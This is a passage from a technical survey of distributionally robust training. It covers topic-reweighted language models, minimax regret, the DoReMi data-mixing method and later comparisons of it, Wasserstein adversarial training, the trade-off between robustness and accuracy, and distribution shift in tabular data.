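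This effect is limited, because an ideal model of the mixture gives every review sentence at least a tenth of the probability that an ideal model of reviews would. Its loss per sentence is therefore at most log 10, or about 2.3, higher. For 15-word sentences, that would raise a perplexity of 32 to at most about 37. The rest of the increase to 43 must come from the model's limited capacity or from the way it was trained. Training time probably contributed, because every model trained for 30,000 batches, which included a tenth as many reviews when reviews were 10% of the data.

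### From arbitrary sentences to topics

Oren and colleagues illustrate the weakness of the joint subpopulation set with a corpus of six possible sentences, one of which is ungrammatical and very rare. When the minimum share α is small enough, the robust model gives all six the same probability, so it produces the ungrammatical sentence as often as any other. With real text and α = 0.2, perplexity on reviews was above 80 for every mixture of reviews and news. As with other joint sets, the adversary had selected noise, in this case garbled sentences that resemble no real source of text.

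Their remedy is to let the adversary change only the shares of topics. If topic z has training share p_z and sentence distribution P_z, the set is

$$\mathcal U = \Big\{\sum_z q_z P_z \;:\; 0\le q_z \le \frac{p_z}{\alpha},\ \sum_z q_z = 1\Big\}$$

This is a group set with a cap, since no topic's share can grow by more than a factor of 1/α. Odd sentences are scattered across the topics, so the adversary can't put extra weight on them alone. The researchers assigned each sentence to one of ten topics using latent Dirichlet allocation, which detects words that tend to occur together. They did not tell the algorithm which sentences were reviews.

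The training algorithm keeps a running average of the loss on each topic. At each step it ranks the topics from highest to lowest loss and gives each one its maximum share, p_z/α, until the shares add up to one. It then multiplies the gradient of each example by q_z/p_z. Suppose three topics have training shares of 10%, 20% and 70% and average losses of 60, 40 and 30. With α = 0.2, the first topic gets a share of 0.5. The second could have a share of 1 but gets the remaining 0.5. Gradients from the first topic count five times, those from the second count two and a half times, and those from the third don't count. Small values of α made training unstable, so the researchers never went below 0.2 and kept every topic's multiplier at 0.1 or more.

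### Subtracting what no model can predict

Topics also differ in irreducible loss. News sentences are longer and more varied than review sentences, so their log loss is higher even under an excellent model. Suppose the lowest possible loss per sentence is 70 for news and 40 for reviews, and the current model's losses are 72 and 50. An adversary that uses raw loss picks news, where the loss can fall by at most 2, and neglects reviews, where it could fall by 10.

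Oren and colleagues therefore subtract a baseline for each topic. The quantity that the adversary maximises becomes

$$\mathbb E_{x\sim P_z}\big[\log P_z(x)-\log p_\theta(x)\big]=\mathrm{KL}(P_z\,\|\,p_\theta)$$

where x is now a whole sentence and p_θ(x) is the probability that the model gives it. This is the excess loss over a model that knows the topic's true distribution. In the example it is 2 for news and 10 for reviews, so the adversary picks reviews.

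Because P_z(x) is unknown, the researchers fitted a bigram model, which predicts each word from only the previous one, to each topic and used its loss as the baseline. This overestimates the irreducible loss. If the overestimate is the same for every topic, the ranking of topics doesn't change. But it is larger for topics with a lot of long-range structure, which a bigram model misses, so those topics get too little weight.

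With 10% reviews, the complete method lowered perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points, to about 37.5, halfway back to 32. An oracle version that knew the source of every sentence did only slightly better. Without the baselines, training concentrated almost entirely on news, and much of the benefit was lost as the share of reviews fell. The method also lowered perplexity by 4 points on hotel reviews from TripAdvisor, which were not in the training data. The improvement came from stereotypical review sentences, such as "huge servings, so plenty for leftovers". Ordinary training remained better on reviews that mentioned accidents or addresses, which read more like news.

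A wrong choice of α raised perplexity by two to three points. For instance, α = 0.2 raised it by about 2 when the training data contained only reviews. The method's guarantee also does not cover the case with the largest gain. With 10% reviews in the training data and α = 0.2, the adversary can raise the share of reviews to at most 50%, so a test on reviews alone is not in the uncertainty set.

### Minimising the worst regret

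Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, turn the baseline into a general criterion. If R_Q(f) is the expected loss of model f on distribution Q, and 𝓕 is the class of available models, the objective is

$$\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal U}\ \Big(R_Q(f)-\min_{f'\in\mathcal F}R_Q(f')\Big)$$

The benchmark is the best available model for Q, which may be worse than the Bayes predictor.

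In their main example, the model predicts a single number under squared loss. The outcome is always 0.1 on the first distribution, and 0 or 1 with equal probability on the second. The only available predictions are 0.3 and 0.6. Predicting 0.3 gives losses of 0.04 and 0.29, and predicting 0.6 gives 0.25 and 0.26. Worst-case loss favours 0.6, although nearly all the loss on the second distribution comes from variance that no prediction can remove. The worst regret is 0.21 for 0.6 and 0.03 for 0.3.

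The criteria also disagree when the model can predict any number. Suppose the labels average 0 in group A and 1 in group B, with noise variances of 0.1 and 0.6, and the model must predict the same number θ for everyone. The groups' losses are 0.1 + θ² and 0.6 + (1 − θ)².

| Criterion | θ | Loss, A | Loss, B | Regret, A | Regret, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss, with 80% of the data from A | 0.20 | 0.14 | 1.24 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
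| Worst-case loss | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Worst-case regret | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The worst-case loss criterion moves the prediction close to B's average because B is noisier. If B's noise variance were 1.1 or more, the prediction would be θ = 1, which fits only group B. Under the regret criterion, the prediction is θ = 0.5 however noisy either group is.

Agarwal and Zhang also give a case in which worst-case loss makes the better choice. Three models have losses of 0, 0.5 and slightly over 0.5 on one distribution, and 1, 0.9 and 0.4 on another. The third model looks like the best compromise, and it has the lowest worst-case loss. The regret criterion picks the second model because it is slightly better on the first distribution, where both have a regret of about 0.5. That regret is large only because the first model, which does badly on the second distribution,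 has zero loss on the first. Regret is therefore a poor criterion when the lowest loss on a distribution comes from a model that nobody would use.

Regret is easier to estimate from a sample than loss, because subtracting the benchmark's loss from the model's cancels much of the noise they share. With squared loss, a convex class of models and weights dQ/dP of at most B, the sampling error in the worst-case regret shrinks roughly as B/n if some model has low regret everywhere. Under the same conditions, the error in the worst-case loss can shrink as slowly as 1/√n.

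Subtracting the lowest achievable loss to get regret doesn't help when the uncertainty set lets the labels change freely. For the 1,000 identical patient records, the adversary can select only patients who need admission or only those who don't, and the lowest achievable loss is zero either way. Regret then equals raw loss, so the best forecast is still 50%. Regret helps when the groups are real and some are noisier than others.

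### The cost of a benchmark

To compute regret, developers must estimate the lowest achievable loss on every distribution in the set. Agarwal and Zhang's algorithm does this by fitting one model to each distribution. It then alternates between raising the weights of the distributions with high regret and refitting a single model to the weighted data. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of distributions, and the theory requires about n² rounds. This is practical for a few groups and a small model, but not for a large network or a set with very many distributions.

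Errors in the benchmark carry over to the model. In the example with groups A and B, if the developer estimates B's irreducible loss as 0.4 instead of 0.6, the chosen prediction moves from 0.5 to 0.6. If the estimate is 0.8, the prediction moves to 0.4. Using raw loss assumes that the two irreducible losses are equal, which is an error of 0.5 and moves the prediction to 0.75. A rough estimate can therefore be much better than none. Irreducible loss is hardest to estimate for small groups, because a flexible network can memorise their training examples and make the irreducible loss look close to zero.

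*Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations* (2024) is a later work on the same objective for data made up of several subpopulations. It notes that researchers have mostly used regret to evaluate models and rarely to train them.

### Every reweighting is robust under some baseline

Słowik and Bottou (2022), in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, study a version of the objective in which each distribution has its own calibration term r_Q:

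$$\min_\theta\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal U}\ \big(R_Q(\theta)-r_Q\big)$$

Setting every term to zero gives worst-case loss, and setting each to the lowest achievable loss gives minimax regret. The link described earlier between robust training and ordinary training on some mixture of the distributions holds for any fixed terms. Słowik and Bottou extend it from finite to infinite collections of distributions, under conditions that include bounded data or something similar. In the example with groups A and B, ordinary training predicts the share of the data that comes from B. Minimising worst-case loss is therefore the same as ordinary training with 75% of the data from B, and minimising worst-case regret is the same as training with 50%.

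They also prove, conversely, that any local minimum of ordinary training, on any mixture, is a local minimum of the robust objective if each r_Q equals that model's loss on Q. For example, the prediction of 0.2 in the table, which ordinary training gives when 80% of the data come from A, is the robust solution for r_A = 0.14 and r_B = 1.24. Calling a model distributionally robust therefore means little unless its developers can justify the calibration terms.

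One reason to measure loss against what is achievable is that some groups are known to have worse data. If one group's photographs come from bad cameras, training on raw worst-case loss improves results slightly on those photographs and makes results much worse for everyone else. Słowik and Bottou recommend first fitting a separate model to each group and checking whether it performs acceptably. If a model doesn't, they see no point in robust training and advise finding out why, for instance whether it has too little data. If the models do perform acceptably, developers can use their losses as calibration terms to train one model that does almost as well on every group. Słowik and Bottou also recommend inspecting the examples with the lowest accuracy after a trial deployment, in case the developers missed a group.

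This procedure shows what loss is achievable for each group before one model is trained for all of them. It needs a short list of groups, so it can't be applied to sets with infinitely many distributions.

### Choosing pretraining data by excess loss

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, used excess loss to decide how much text from each source should go into the training data of a large language model. Their method has three steps:

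1. Train a small reference model on a default mixture of the sources, which they call domains.
2. Train a second small model, the proxy, with the group algorithm, raising the weight of each domain according to the proxy's excess loss over the reference model.
3. Average the domain weights over the whole of step 2, discard the proxy, and train a large model in the ordinary way on data drawn with those weights.

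If domain i has N_i tokens (words or parts of words) in a batch, its excess loss is

$$\lambda_i=\frac1{N_i}\sum_{j=1}^{N_i}\max\{\ell_{\theta,j}-\ell_{\text{ref},j},\,0\}$$

where the two losses are those of the proxy and the reference model on token j. The reference model's loss isn't the lowest achievable loss. If the reference model itself has learned a domain badly, the proxy's excess loss there will be small, and the domain may get too little weight. Replacing negative values with zero adds a second distortion, since a domain on which the two models are equally good on average still gets a positive score if their losses differ from token to token.

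The main test used the Pile, a collection of 22 domains. Using small models with 280 million parameters, the method raised the share of general web text from 11% to 61% and cut the share of arXiv papers from 11% to 0.4%. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on the new mixture was 6.5 percentage points more accurate, on average over five question-answering and text-completion tasks, than one trained on the default mixture. It reached the default model's final accuracy in 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. Perplexity fell on all 22 domains, even those whose share had shrunk. Finding the domain weights took 8% of the computation needed to train the large model. On a second dataset, with eight domains, the method was run twice, with the weights from the first round serving as the reference mixture for the second. The final weights performed as well as weights that other developers had tuned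 on the test tasks.

Using the proxy's loss alone, or the reference model's loss alone, gave smaller gains than using the difference between them. At one billion parameters, the robustly trained proxy had higher perplexity than an ordinary model of the same size on all 22 domains. Its domain weights still improved other models trained in the ordinary way, so the benefit in this case came entirely from the choice of data.

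### Whether the gains held

Later comparisons used simpler mixtures as baselines, and DoReMi's advantage often disappeared. *Adaptive Data Optimization* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compared DoReMi's weights with the natural mixture of the Pile, which weights each domain by its share of the tokens. *Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) used equal sampling across domains as its baseline, both on SlimPajama, another text collection, and on five smaller combinations of its domains. *DataFlex* (2026) used SlimPajama's natural proportions. The table lists their results in that order. Higher accuracy and lower perplexity are better.

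| Model size and data | Measure | Simple mixture | DoReMi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million, the Pile | Accuracy over seven tasks | 46.3% | 45.5% |
| 1.3 billion, the Pile | Accuracy over seven tasks | 58.5% | 57.5% |
| 160 million, all of SlimPajama | Perplexity | 26.4 | 27.1 |
| 160 million, web text, code and Wikipedia | Perplexity | 41.6 | 48.5 |
| 3 billion, 6 billion tokens of SlimPajama | Log perplexity | 3.41 | 3.36 |

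DoReMi beat equal sampling on three of Chen and colleagues' six datasets, by 0.2 to 0.4 points of perplexity, and lost on the other three by 0.7 to 6.9 points. In the *DataFlex* comparison, its perplexity was about 5% lower than that of the natural mixture. It also scored higher on MMLU, with 25.6% against 25.2%, but random guessing on this four-choice test scores 25%.

None of these studies repeated the original experiment with 8 billion parameters, so they don't show that its result was wrong. But they do suggest that much of the improvement came from comparing with a weak default. Jiang and colleagues also tested the Pile's default weights with their smaller model, which reached 45.4% accuracy, almost the same as with DoReMi's weights. They add that the weights depend on the tokenizer, so developers who change it may have to run the method again. All the comparisons measure average performance,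 so a robust method might still do better on the worst domain.

Chen and colleagues trace the failures to an assumption about how domains interact. DoReMi raises a domain's weight according to that domain's own excess loss, as if training on one domain had no effect on the others. Their own method, Aioli, measures during training how text from each domain changes the loss on every other domain. It beat equal sampling on all six datasets, by an average of 0.27 perplexity points. Equal sampling is not always a strong baseline. In *TANDEM* (2026), where data was limited, it had a perplexity of 31.5, compared with 28.1 for an optimised mixture.

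Jiang and colleagues kept the idea of measuring loss against what is achievable but dropped the adversary and the reference model. As training proceeds, they fit a curve to the loss on each domain k after n examples:

$$\hat L_k(n)=\varepsilon_k+\beta_k n^{-\alpha_k}$$

Here ε_k is an estimate of the irreducible loss, and α_k measures how quickly the domain's loss is falling. The slope of the curve is −α_k(L̂_k(n) − ε_k)/n, so a domain gets more weight if its loss is well above ε_k and still falling fast. An earlier method, ODM, favours domains with high raw loss. Computer code is more predictable than most text, so its raw loss is low even when the model can still improve on it. ODM reached a loss of 1.54 on code, compared with 1.40 for the new method. The new method had the highest average accuracy at both model sizes, 47.0% and 59.0%, and added less than 0.4% to the training time of the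 larger model.

Other rival methods search for a good mixture without a worst-case objective. *RegMix* (2024) trains many small models on different mixtures and uses regression to predict which mixture will work best. It reports a mixture that gave general web text 87% of the weight. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) found a mixture with an average accuracy of 48.5%, against 48.2% for RegMix's. Its search used less than an eightieth of DoReMi's computation, and DoReMi's weights oscillated during training. If developers can get feedback from the task they care about, they have even less reason to prepare for the worst case. *DUET* (2025) used such feedback to find that one domain mattered far more than the others, and its mixture did better than DoReMi's more even one.

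The worst-case objective is still used when one model has to serve several known purposes. *GRAPE* (2025) applies it to target tasks instead of data sources, and gives more weight to the tasks on which the model is improving most slowly. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses it to decide how much a model should train on each domain when it learns from several teacher models. Because the training signals are noisy and outliers can dominate the worst case, the method also uses techniques from classical robust statistics.

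## Small changes to each input: Wasserstein balls and adversarial training

A photograph taken through a scratched lens differs from every training image, so an adversary that only reweights the data can never produce it. An adversary that can choose any distribution in a Wasserstein ball can, because it can move data points. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) showed how to train neural networks against such an adversary in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*. They were mainly concerned with adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to change the model's answer.

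### A price for each move

Let c(z, z₀) be the cost of moving an example from z₀ to z, such as the squared distance between them, and let ρ be the adversary's average budget per example. Searching over every distribution within the budget looks hopeless, but a duality result reduces the problem to a separate search around each example:

$$\max_{Q:\,W_c(Q,P)\le\rho}\mathbb E_Q[\ell(\theta;z)]=\min_{\gamma\ge0}\Big\{\gamma\rho+\mathbb E_{P}\big[\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_0)\big]\Big\},\qquad \phi_\gamma(\theta;z_0)=\max_z\big\{\ell(\theta;z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_0)\big\}$$

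Here γ sets the penalty for moving an example, and the adversary moves it only as long as the loss grows faster than the penalty. Sinha and colleagues fix γ instead of ρ and minimise the mean of φ. At each step, their algorithm draws an example, makes 15 small changes to it that increase ℓ − γc, and updates the model on the result. This takes five to ten times as long as ordinary training.

The inner search is reliable only if the penalty weight γ is high enough. Suppose the loss near an input has slope g and curvature L. Moving the input a distance d then raises the loss by about gd + ½Ld² and incurs a penalty of γd². If 2γ is greater than L, the loss minus the penalty has a single peak at d = g/(2γ − L), and gradient ascent finds it. With g = L = 1, the best move is 1/3 when γ = 2 and 1 when γ = 1. If 2γ is less than L, there may be many peaks, and the search can stop at a poor one. The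 loss must also be smooth in the input. Finding the worst move is NP-hard for networks built from ReLU units, which have a kink at zero, so Sinha and colleagues recommend smooth units.

Under these conditions, the method gives a guarantee. If ρ̂ is the average cost of the moves that the search makes on the training data, the mean loss on the moved examples equals the worst-case risk over the ball of radius ρ̂ around those data. For the true distribution, with high probability and for every ρ,

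$$\text{worst-case risk}\ \le\ \gamma\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_i)+\varepsilon_n$$

where εₙ shrinks as 1/√n. Sinha and colleagues concede that εₙ may be too large for security-critical uses, and their plots of the guarantee leave it out.

On the MNIST handwritten digits, the inner problem had a single peak for 98% of the training images. When the penalty on changing an image was halved, over 10% of the images no longer met this condition, and the method became a heuristic like its competitors. The method matched or beat these competitors against imperceptible changes and did worse against large ones.

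They also tested a real change in the environment. A controller learned to balance a pole on a cart while an adversary perturbed the pole's angle and its rate of change after each push. With the original pole, this robust controller and an ordinary one both lasted about 400 steps, the maximum. With a heavier pole, the ordinary controller lasted 150 steps and the robust one 334.

### A carried label may not be the true one

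Sinha and colleagues give any change of label an infinite cost, so each moved input keeps its label. If changing a label has a finite cost κ, the adversary can flip up to a fraction ρ/κ of the labels. With the logistic loss, flipping the label of an example with margin m raises its loss by exactly m, so the adversary gains from a flip when m exceeds γκ. It therefore flips the labels of the examples that the model classifies correctly with the most confidence, and raising a margin above γκ doesn't reduce the training loss. If γκ is 3, for instance, the confidence that minimizes this loss is about 95%.

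Sinha and colleagues call the version with infinite cost a covariate-shift adversary. That name is accurate only if the true label stays the same everywhere the input can move. Otherwise, some moved inputs keep a label that is no longer correct, and P(y | x) changes.

Suppose half of all inputs lie at −r with a negative label and half at r with a positive label, and an adversary may move each input by up to ε. If ε is below r, negative inputs stay below zero and positive ones stay above it, so a classifier that predicts the input's sign makes no errors. If ε is above r, the adversary can move inputs from both classes to zero. Any label a classifier gives at zero is wrong for one class, so its worst-case error is at least 50%, and always predicting the same label achieves this minimum.

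When inputs can move by less than r, robust training has an advantage over ordinary training, even with a flexible model and unlimited data. A threshold at 0.99r also classifies every training input correctly, but a tiny change to an input can cause it to misclassify that input. By contrast, the Bayes predictor is already optimal for every distribution in a covariate-only reweighting set, because none of these distributions contains an input that never occurs in training.

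The example also shows that an attainable objective can be the wrong one. Let r = 1, and suppose that the true label changes at −0.5 instead of zero. The learner can't tell this from the training data, which contain nothing between −1 and 1. At ε = 0.8, the threshold at zero still has no worst-case error. But an input at −0.3 is truly positive, and any classifier with no worst-case error must label it negative, because the negative example at −1 can move there and keep its label. The labels of moved examples are always correct only for radii up to 0.5. For radii between 0.5 and 1, a classifier can still have no worst-case error, but only if it mislabels some inputs.

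### Limits on each input and limits on the average

Most adversarial training limits how far each input may move, as in this example. Sinha and colleagues' Wasserstein ball limits only the average transport cost, so the adversary can leave most inputs unchanged and move a few a long way. In the example with r = 1, an average distance of 0.1 is enough to move 10% of the inputs across the boundary. Under an average limit, every classifier has nonzero worst-case error at every positive radius.

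*Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) measured the difference on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One adversarially trained network was 73.9% accurate on unaltered images. When no pixel of any image could change by more than 8/255 of its range, the strongest attack reduced accuracy to 39.4%. When the limit of 8/255 applied only to the average over images, accuracy fell to 1.9%. Under an average limit, an attacker can leave images that the model already gets wrong unchanged and alter those near the decision boundary only slightly, which allows larger changes to the rest. A model trained against one kind of ball may therefore have almost no protection against another with the same nominal radius.

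### How far apart real classes are

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether the usual radii are small enough for a perfect robust classifier to exist. For every training image in four datasets, they found the nearest image of a different class, measuring distance by the largest change in any pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column below gives half the smallest distance in each dataset, which corresponds to r in the example.

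| Dataset | Usual radius | Smallest distance between classes | Half that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

For SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, they first set aside a few duplicate or very noisy images. The usual radius is less than half the distance in every row. Distances from test images to training images of other classes were slightly larger.

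Yang and colleagues prove that a perfect robust classifier exists whenever the radius is below r. Their classifier picks the class with the closest member. An input that has moved by less than r is still within r of its own class and more than r from every other class, so the predicted class doesn't change. But building this classifier requires knowing every image each class can contain. The researchers measured distances in finite samples, which they acknowledge does not prove that the full distributions are separated.

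Separation is also less common outside image collections. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) examined 13 other datasets and found separated classes in eight. The other five contained examples with very similar features but different labels, and separating the classes meant removing between 3% and 32% of the data. Hospital records are likely to resemble these five. For the 1,000 patients with identical records but different outcomes, the distance between the classes is zero, so no radius is small enough to keep the classes apart.

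### A conflict built into the distribution

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a case in which no classifier can be both accurate and robust. The label y is −1 or 1 with equal probability. One feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each of d further features is normal with variance 1 and mean ηy, where η is small. Each of these d features is barely correlated with y, but if η = 3/√d, their average has the same sign as y 99.9% of the time.

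With 10,000 weak features, η is 0.03. An adversary that moves every feature by 0.06 can shift the mean from 0.03 to −0.03, and the classifier that averages these features is then wrong 99.9% of the time. Tsipras and colleagues prove that against such an adversary, any classifier with ordinary accuracy 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most 19δ, so a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. A classifier that uses only the first feature has 95% ordinary accuracy and 95% robust accuracy. More data would not raise this limit, because it comes from the distribution.

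This adversary moves examples to inputs where their labels are almost certainly wrong. For a typical positive example whose first feature is also positive, the first feature still favours the positive label by 19 to 1 after the move, but the weak features together favour the negative label by e¹⁸ to 1. In the training distribution, about one in 3.5 million such inputs would be positive. The set therefore allows an extreme conditional shift, even though no feature moved far.

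Yang and colleagues object that the example doesn't resemble image data. Its classes overlap, and the limit applies only if the adversary can move each weak feature by at least the distance between the two class means. On the image datasets they measured, the usual radii are well below the distance between classes. They conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods, not from the task. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection, noting that even where a perfect robust classifier exists, networks may get their accuracy from fragile features that a robustly trained network can't rely on.

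### Changes that people notice and the model ignores

A model can also be too robust if the labels carried over to changed inputs are wrong. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for small changes to MNIST digits that alter what people see but not the model's answer. For each digit, their program found the closest image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and moved the original toward it within the allowed radius. They also edited some images by hand. Forty people then labelled the results, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit.

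The program's changes succeeded on 21% of images at a radius of 0.3 and on 37% at 0.4. Hand edits at 0.4 succeeded on 88%. The researchers then tested a model proven to keep at least 87% accuracy on the test images under any change of up to 0.4, with accuracy measured against the labels carried over from the original images. On the program's images at that radius, the model's answers matched the original labels 96% of the time but matched people's answers only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited images, it agreed with people 12% of the time.

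Robust training made this problem worse. Among the program's images at 0.4 that changed people's answers, an ordinary network gave the same answer as people on 51%, while a network trained against changes of up to 0.3 did so on 16%. Networks trained at radii below 0.1 were also more vulnerable than the ordinary one. Rotating and shifting the training images reduced the problem but did not remove it.

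These results show that separation between classes doesn't guarantee that an altered image keeps its true label. A radius of 0.3 is below half the smallest distance between MNIST classes, so a perfect robust classifier exists for the data, yet people see a different digit in a fifth of the altered images. Tramèr and colleagues also cite work in which changes of 25/255, or about 0.098, reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10, where half the distance between classes is 0.106. As in the example with the true boundary at −0.5, the training images leave a wide gap between classes, and the true label can change partway across it. The usual CIFAR-10 radius of 0.031 is much smaller, so this evidence gives little reason to doubt the carried labels at that radius.

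A better distance measure would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect one is as hard to find as a perfect classifier. Under a perfect measure, every image would be closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class, so a classifier could label it correctly by comparing it with one labelled image from each class.

### Correct labels and lower accuracy

Ordinary accuracy can fall even when the original label is still correct for every moved input. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) assume that P(y | x) is the same at the moved input as at the original, and that the model class contains a predictor with no ordinary or robust error. Under these assumptions, there would be no trade-off with infinite data, so any loss of accuracy must come from having too little data.

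A version of their three-dimensional example shows how this happens. The true rule is y = θ·x with θ = (1, 0, 1), and the labels have no noise. The input coordinates are independent with mean zero, and the first has variance 1 and the second variance 9. The only training example is x = (0, 0, 1) with y = 1. Many parameter vectors fit it, and training picks the shortest, (0, 0, 1). Its mean squared error on new inputs is 1, because it misses the effect of the first coordinate.

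We now add the altered input (1, 1, 0), whose true label is also 1. The shortest vector that fits both examples is (0.5, 0.5, 1). It is closer to the truth than before in the first coordinate but further away in the second, where inputs vary more. Its error is 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 9 = 2.5, which is two and a half times what it was before we added this correctly labelled example. Enough further examples would determine all three parameters and remove the error.

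Unlabelled inputs can help because they show which directions matter most. In robust self-training, the developer trains an ordinary model, uses it to label a large set of unlabelled inputs, and then trains robustly on both sets. In the example, this selects the vector that fits both labelled points and whose predictions on typical inputs are closest to the ordinary model's. That vector is (0.9, 0.1, 1), and its error is only 0.1. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that in noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, the new model's ordinary error is never higher than the original model's, and its robust error is never higher than its own ordinary error.

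They then tested it on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled images and a radius of 8/255. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalises changes in the model's prediction when the input is perturbed.

| Training | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial, with unlabelled images | 91.8% | 58.5% |
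| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| TRADES, with unlabelled images | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The unlabelled images recovered about half of the lost accuracy and also improved robustness. For small rotations and shifts, robust training instead raised ordinary accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%, and unlabelled images raised it further to 95.8%.

Other evidence points to a shortage of data. When Yang and colleagues trained a network adversarially on CIFAR-10, its accuracy under attack was about 93% on the training images and 44% on new ones. The network was flexible enough to fit the training images but generalised poorly. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, narrowed the gap. With TRADES on SVHN, it raised accuracy under attack from 54% to 62%. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) proves that for some separated classes, a robust linear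 classifier needs more data as the number of input features grows, while an accurate one does not.

The effect of dataset size is not entirely settled. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy on small samples of MNIST and reduced it on larger ones. Raghunathan and colleagues later found that the loss of accuracy from adversarial training on CIFAR-10 shrank as they added labelled images. Both patterns fit a theoretical result that Raghunathan and colleagues cite, in which the loss from guarding against small changes first rises with more data and then falls to zero.

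A developer with limited data may therefore still fail to meet an attainable objective. A suitable model may exist and the network may be able to represent it, but there can be too few training examples to identify it. More labelled data, unlabelled data or better regularisation can then help. None of these can fix a radius that is too large for the original labels to remain correct on the perturbed inputs.

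### Robust accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The trade-off has narrowed since these papers but remains. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, with ordinary models. For each dataset, the table shows the most robust model and the most accurate ordinary one.

| Dataset and radius | Robust model, unaltered images | Robust model, under attack | Best ordinary model, unaltered images |
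|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

Part of the difference in ordinary accuracy comes from network design. Where Bunzel could compare robust and ordinary versions of the same network, robust training lowered ordinary accuracy by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The newest model in the ranking dates from 2024, so newer models may do better than these figures suggest.

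Researchers are still working on the trade-off for small networks. *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports a better balance on CIFAR-100 than nine methods from the previous five years. One of those methods, from 2023, was 52.1% accurate on unaltered images and 24.3% accurate under attack.

Adversarial training has also spread to larger models. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes its use in models that combine images and text, and in language models that must resist jailbreak prompts designed to bypass their safety training. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) finds that adversarial fine-tuning still makes image-and-text models less accurate on ordinary inputs. It proposes a method that avoids much of this loss, but calls maintaining accuracy on both ordinary and adversarial inputs a critical open problem.

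Whether robustness is worth the lost accuracy depends on how often someone will alter the inputs. Yang and colleagues point out that a self-driving car mostly meets ordinary street signs, so its designers may prefer an accurate model to a robust one. If developers are worried about a natural change, such as a different population of users, a ball of imperceptible pixel changes probably doesn't contain it.

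### Intersecting two balls under covariate shift

Wasserstein balls can also help when only the inputs shift, if they describe uncertainty about the label at a new input. Wang, Chen and Wang (2024), in *Contextual Optimization under Covariate Shift*, consider a decision-maker who sees one new input x and must act before learning y. They assume that P(y | x) has not changed, but it is hard to estimate where the historical data are thin.

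They estimate the distribution of y at x in two ways. One estimate, μ̂₁, uses the outcomes of similar past cases. It works well where there are many such cases and badly elsewhere. The other, μ̂₂, comes from a parametric model such as a linear regression, which extrapolates more steadily but may have the wrong form. The uncertainty set contains only distributions close to both:

$$\mathcal U(x)=\{\mu:\ W_p(\mu,\hat\mu_1)\le\varepsilon_1,\ \ W_p(\mu,\hat\mu_2)\le\varepsilon_2\}$$

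Suppose a shop is choosing its stock for an unusually hot day. One ball is centred on an estimate from similar past days, with average sales of 10 and a radius of 4. The other is centred on a regression estimate, with average sales of 14 and a radius of 2. If W is the average distance moved, the first ball allows averages from 6 to 14 and the second from 12 to 16, so their intersection allows only averages from 12 to 14. On a day even further from the records, the first radius would grow and the regression would have more influence on the intersection. If both radii are too small, the balls do not overlap and the intersection is empty.

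Wang and colleagues argue that a single ball large enough to contain the shift is often too conservative, and report good results in predicting incomes and choosing investment portfolios. Their method protects against errors in estimating a stable relationship. If the relationship has changed since the data were collected, both estimates may be wrong in the same direction, and the intersection of the balls around them can exclude the true distribution.

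## Natural shifts in census, traffic and other tabular data

Methods that let only the inputs shift give no protection if the relationship between inputs and labels has changed. In *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured how often this relationship changes in tabular data. The August 2025 version of their benchmark, WhyShift, covers 8 datasets, 172 pairs of distributions, and 45 methods in 90,000 configurations. Changes in the relationship between inputs and labels, called conditional shifts, were the most common kind of shift. Robust methods did no better than ordinary ones, and the class of model and its tuning affected performance more than the uncertainty set or its radius.

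The results for individual places come from the smaller 2023 conference version, *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, which covered 5 datasets, 22 methods and 86,000 configurations.

### Splitting a drop in accuracy into two parts

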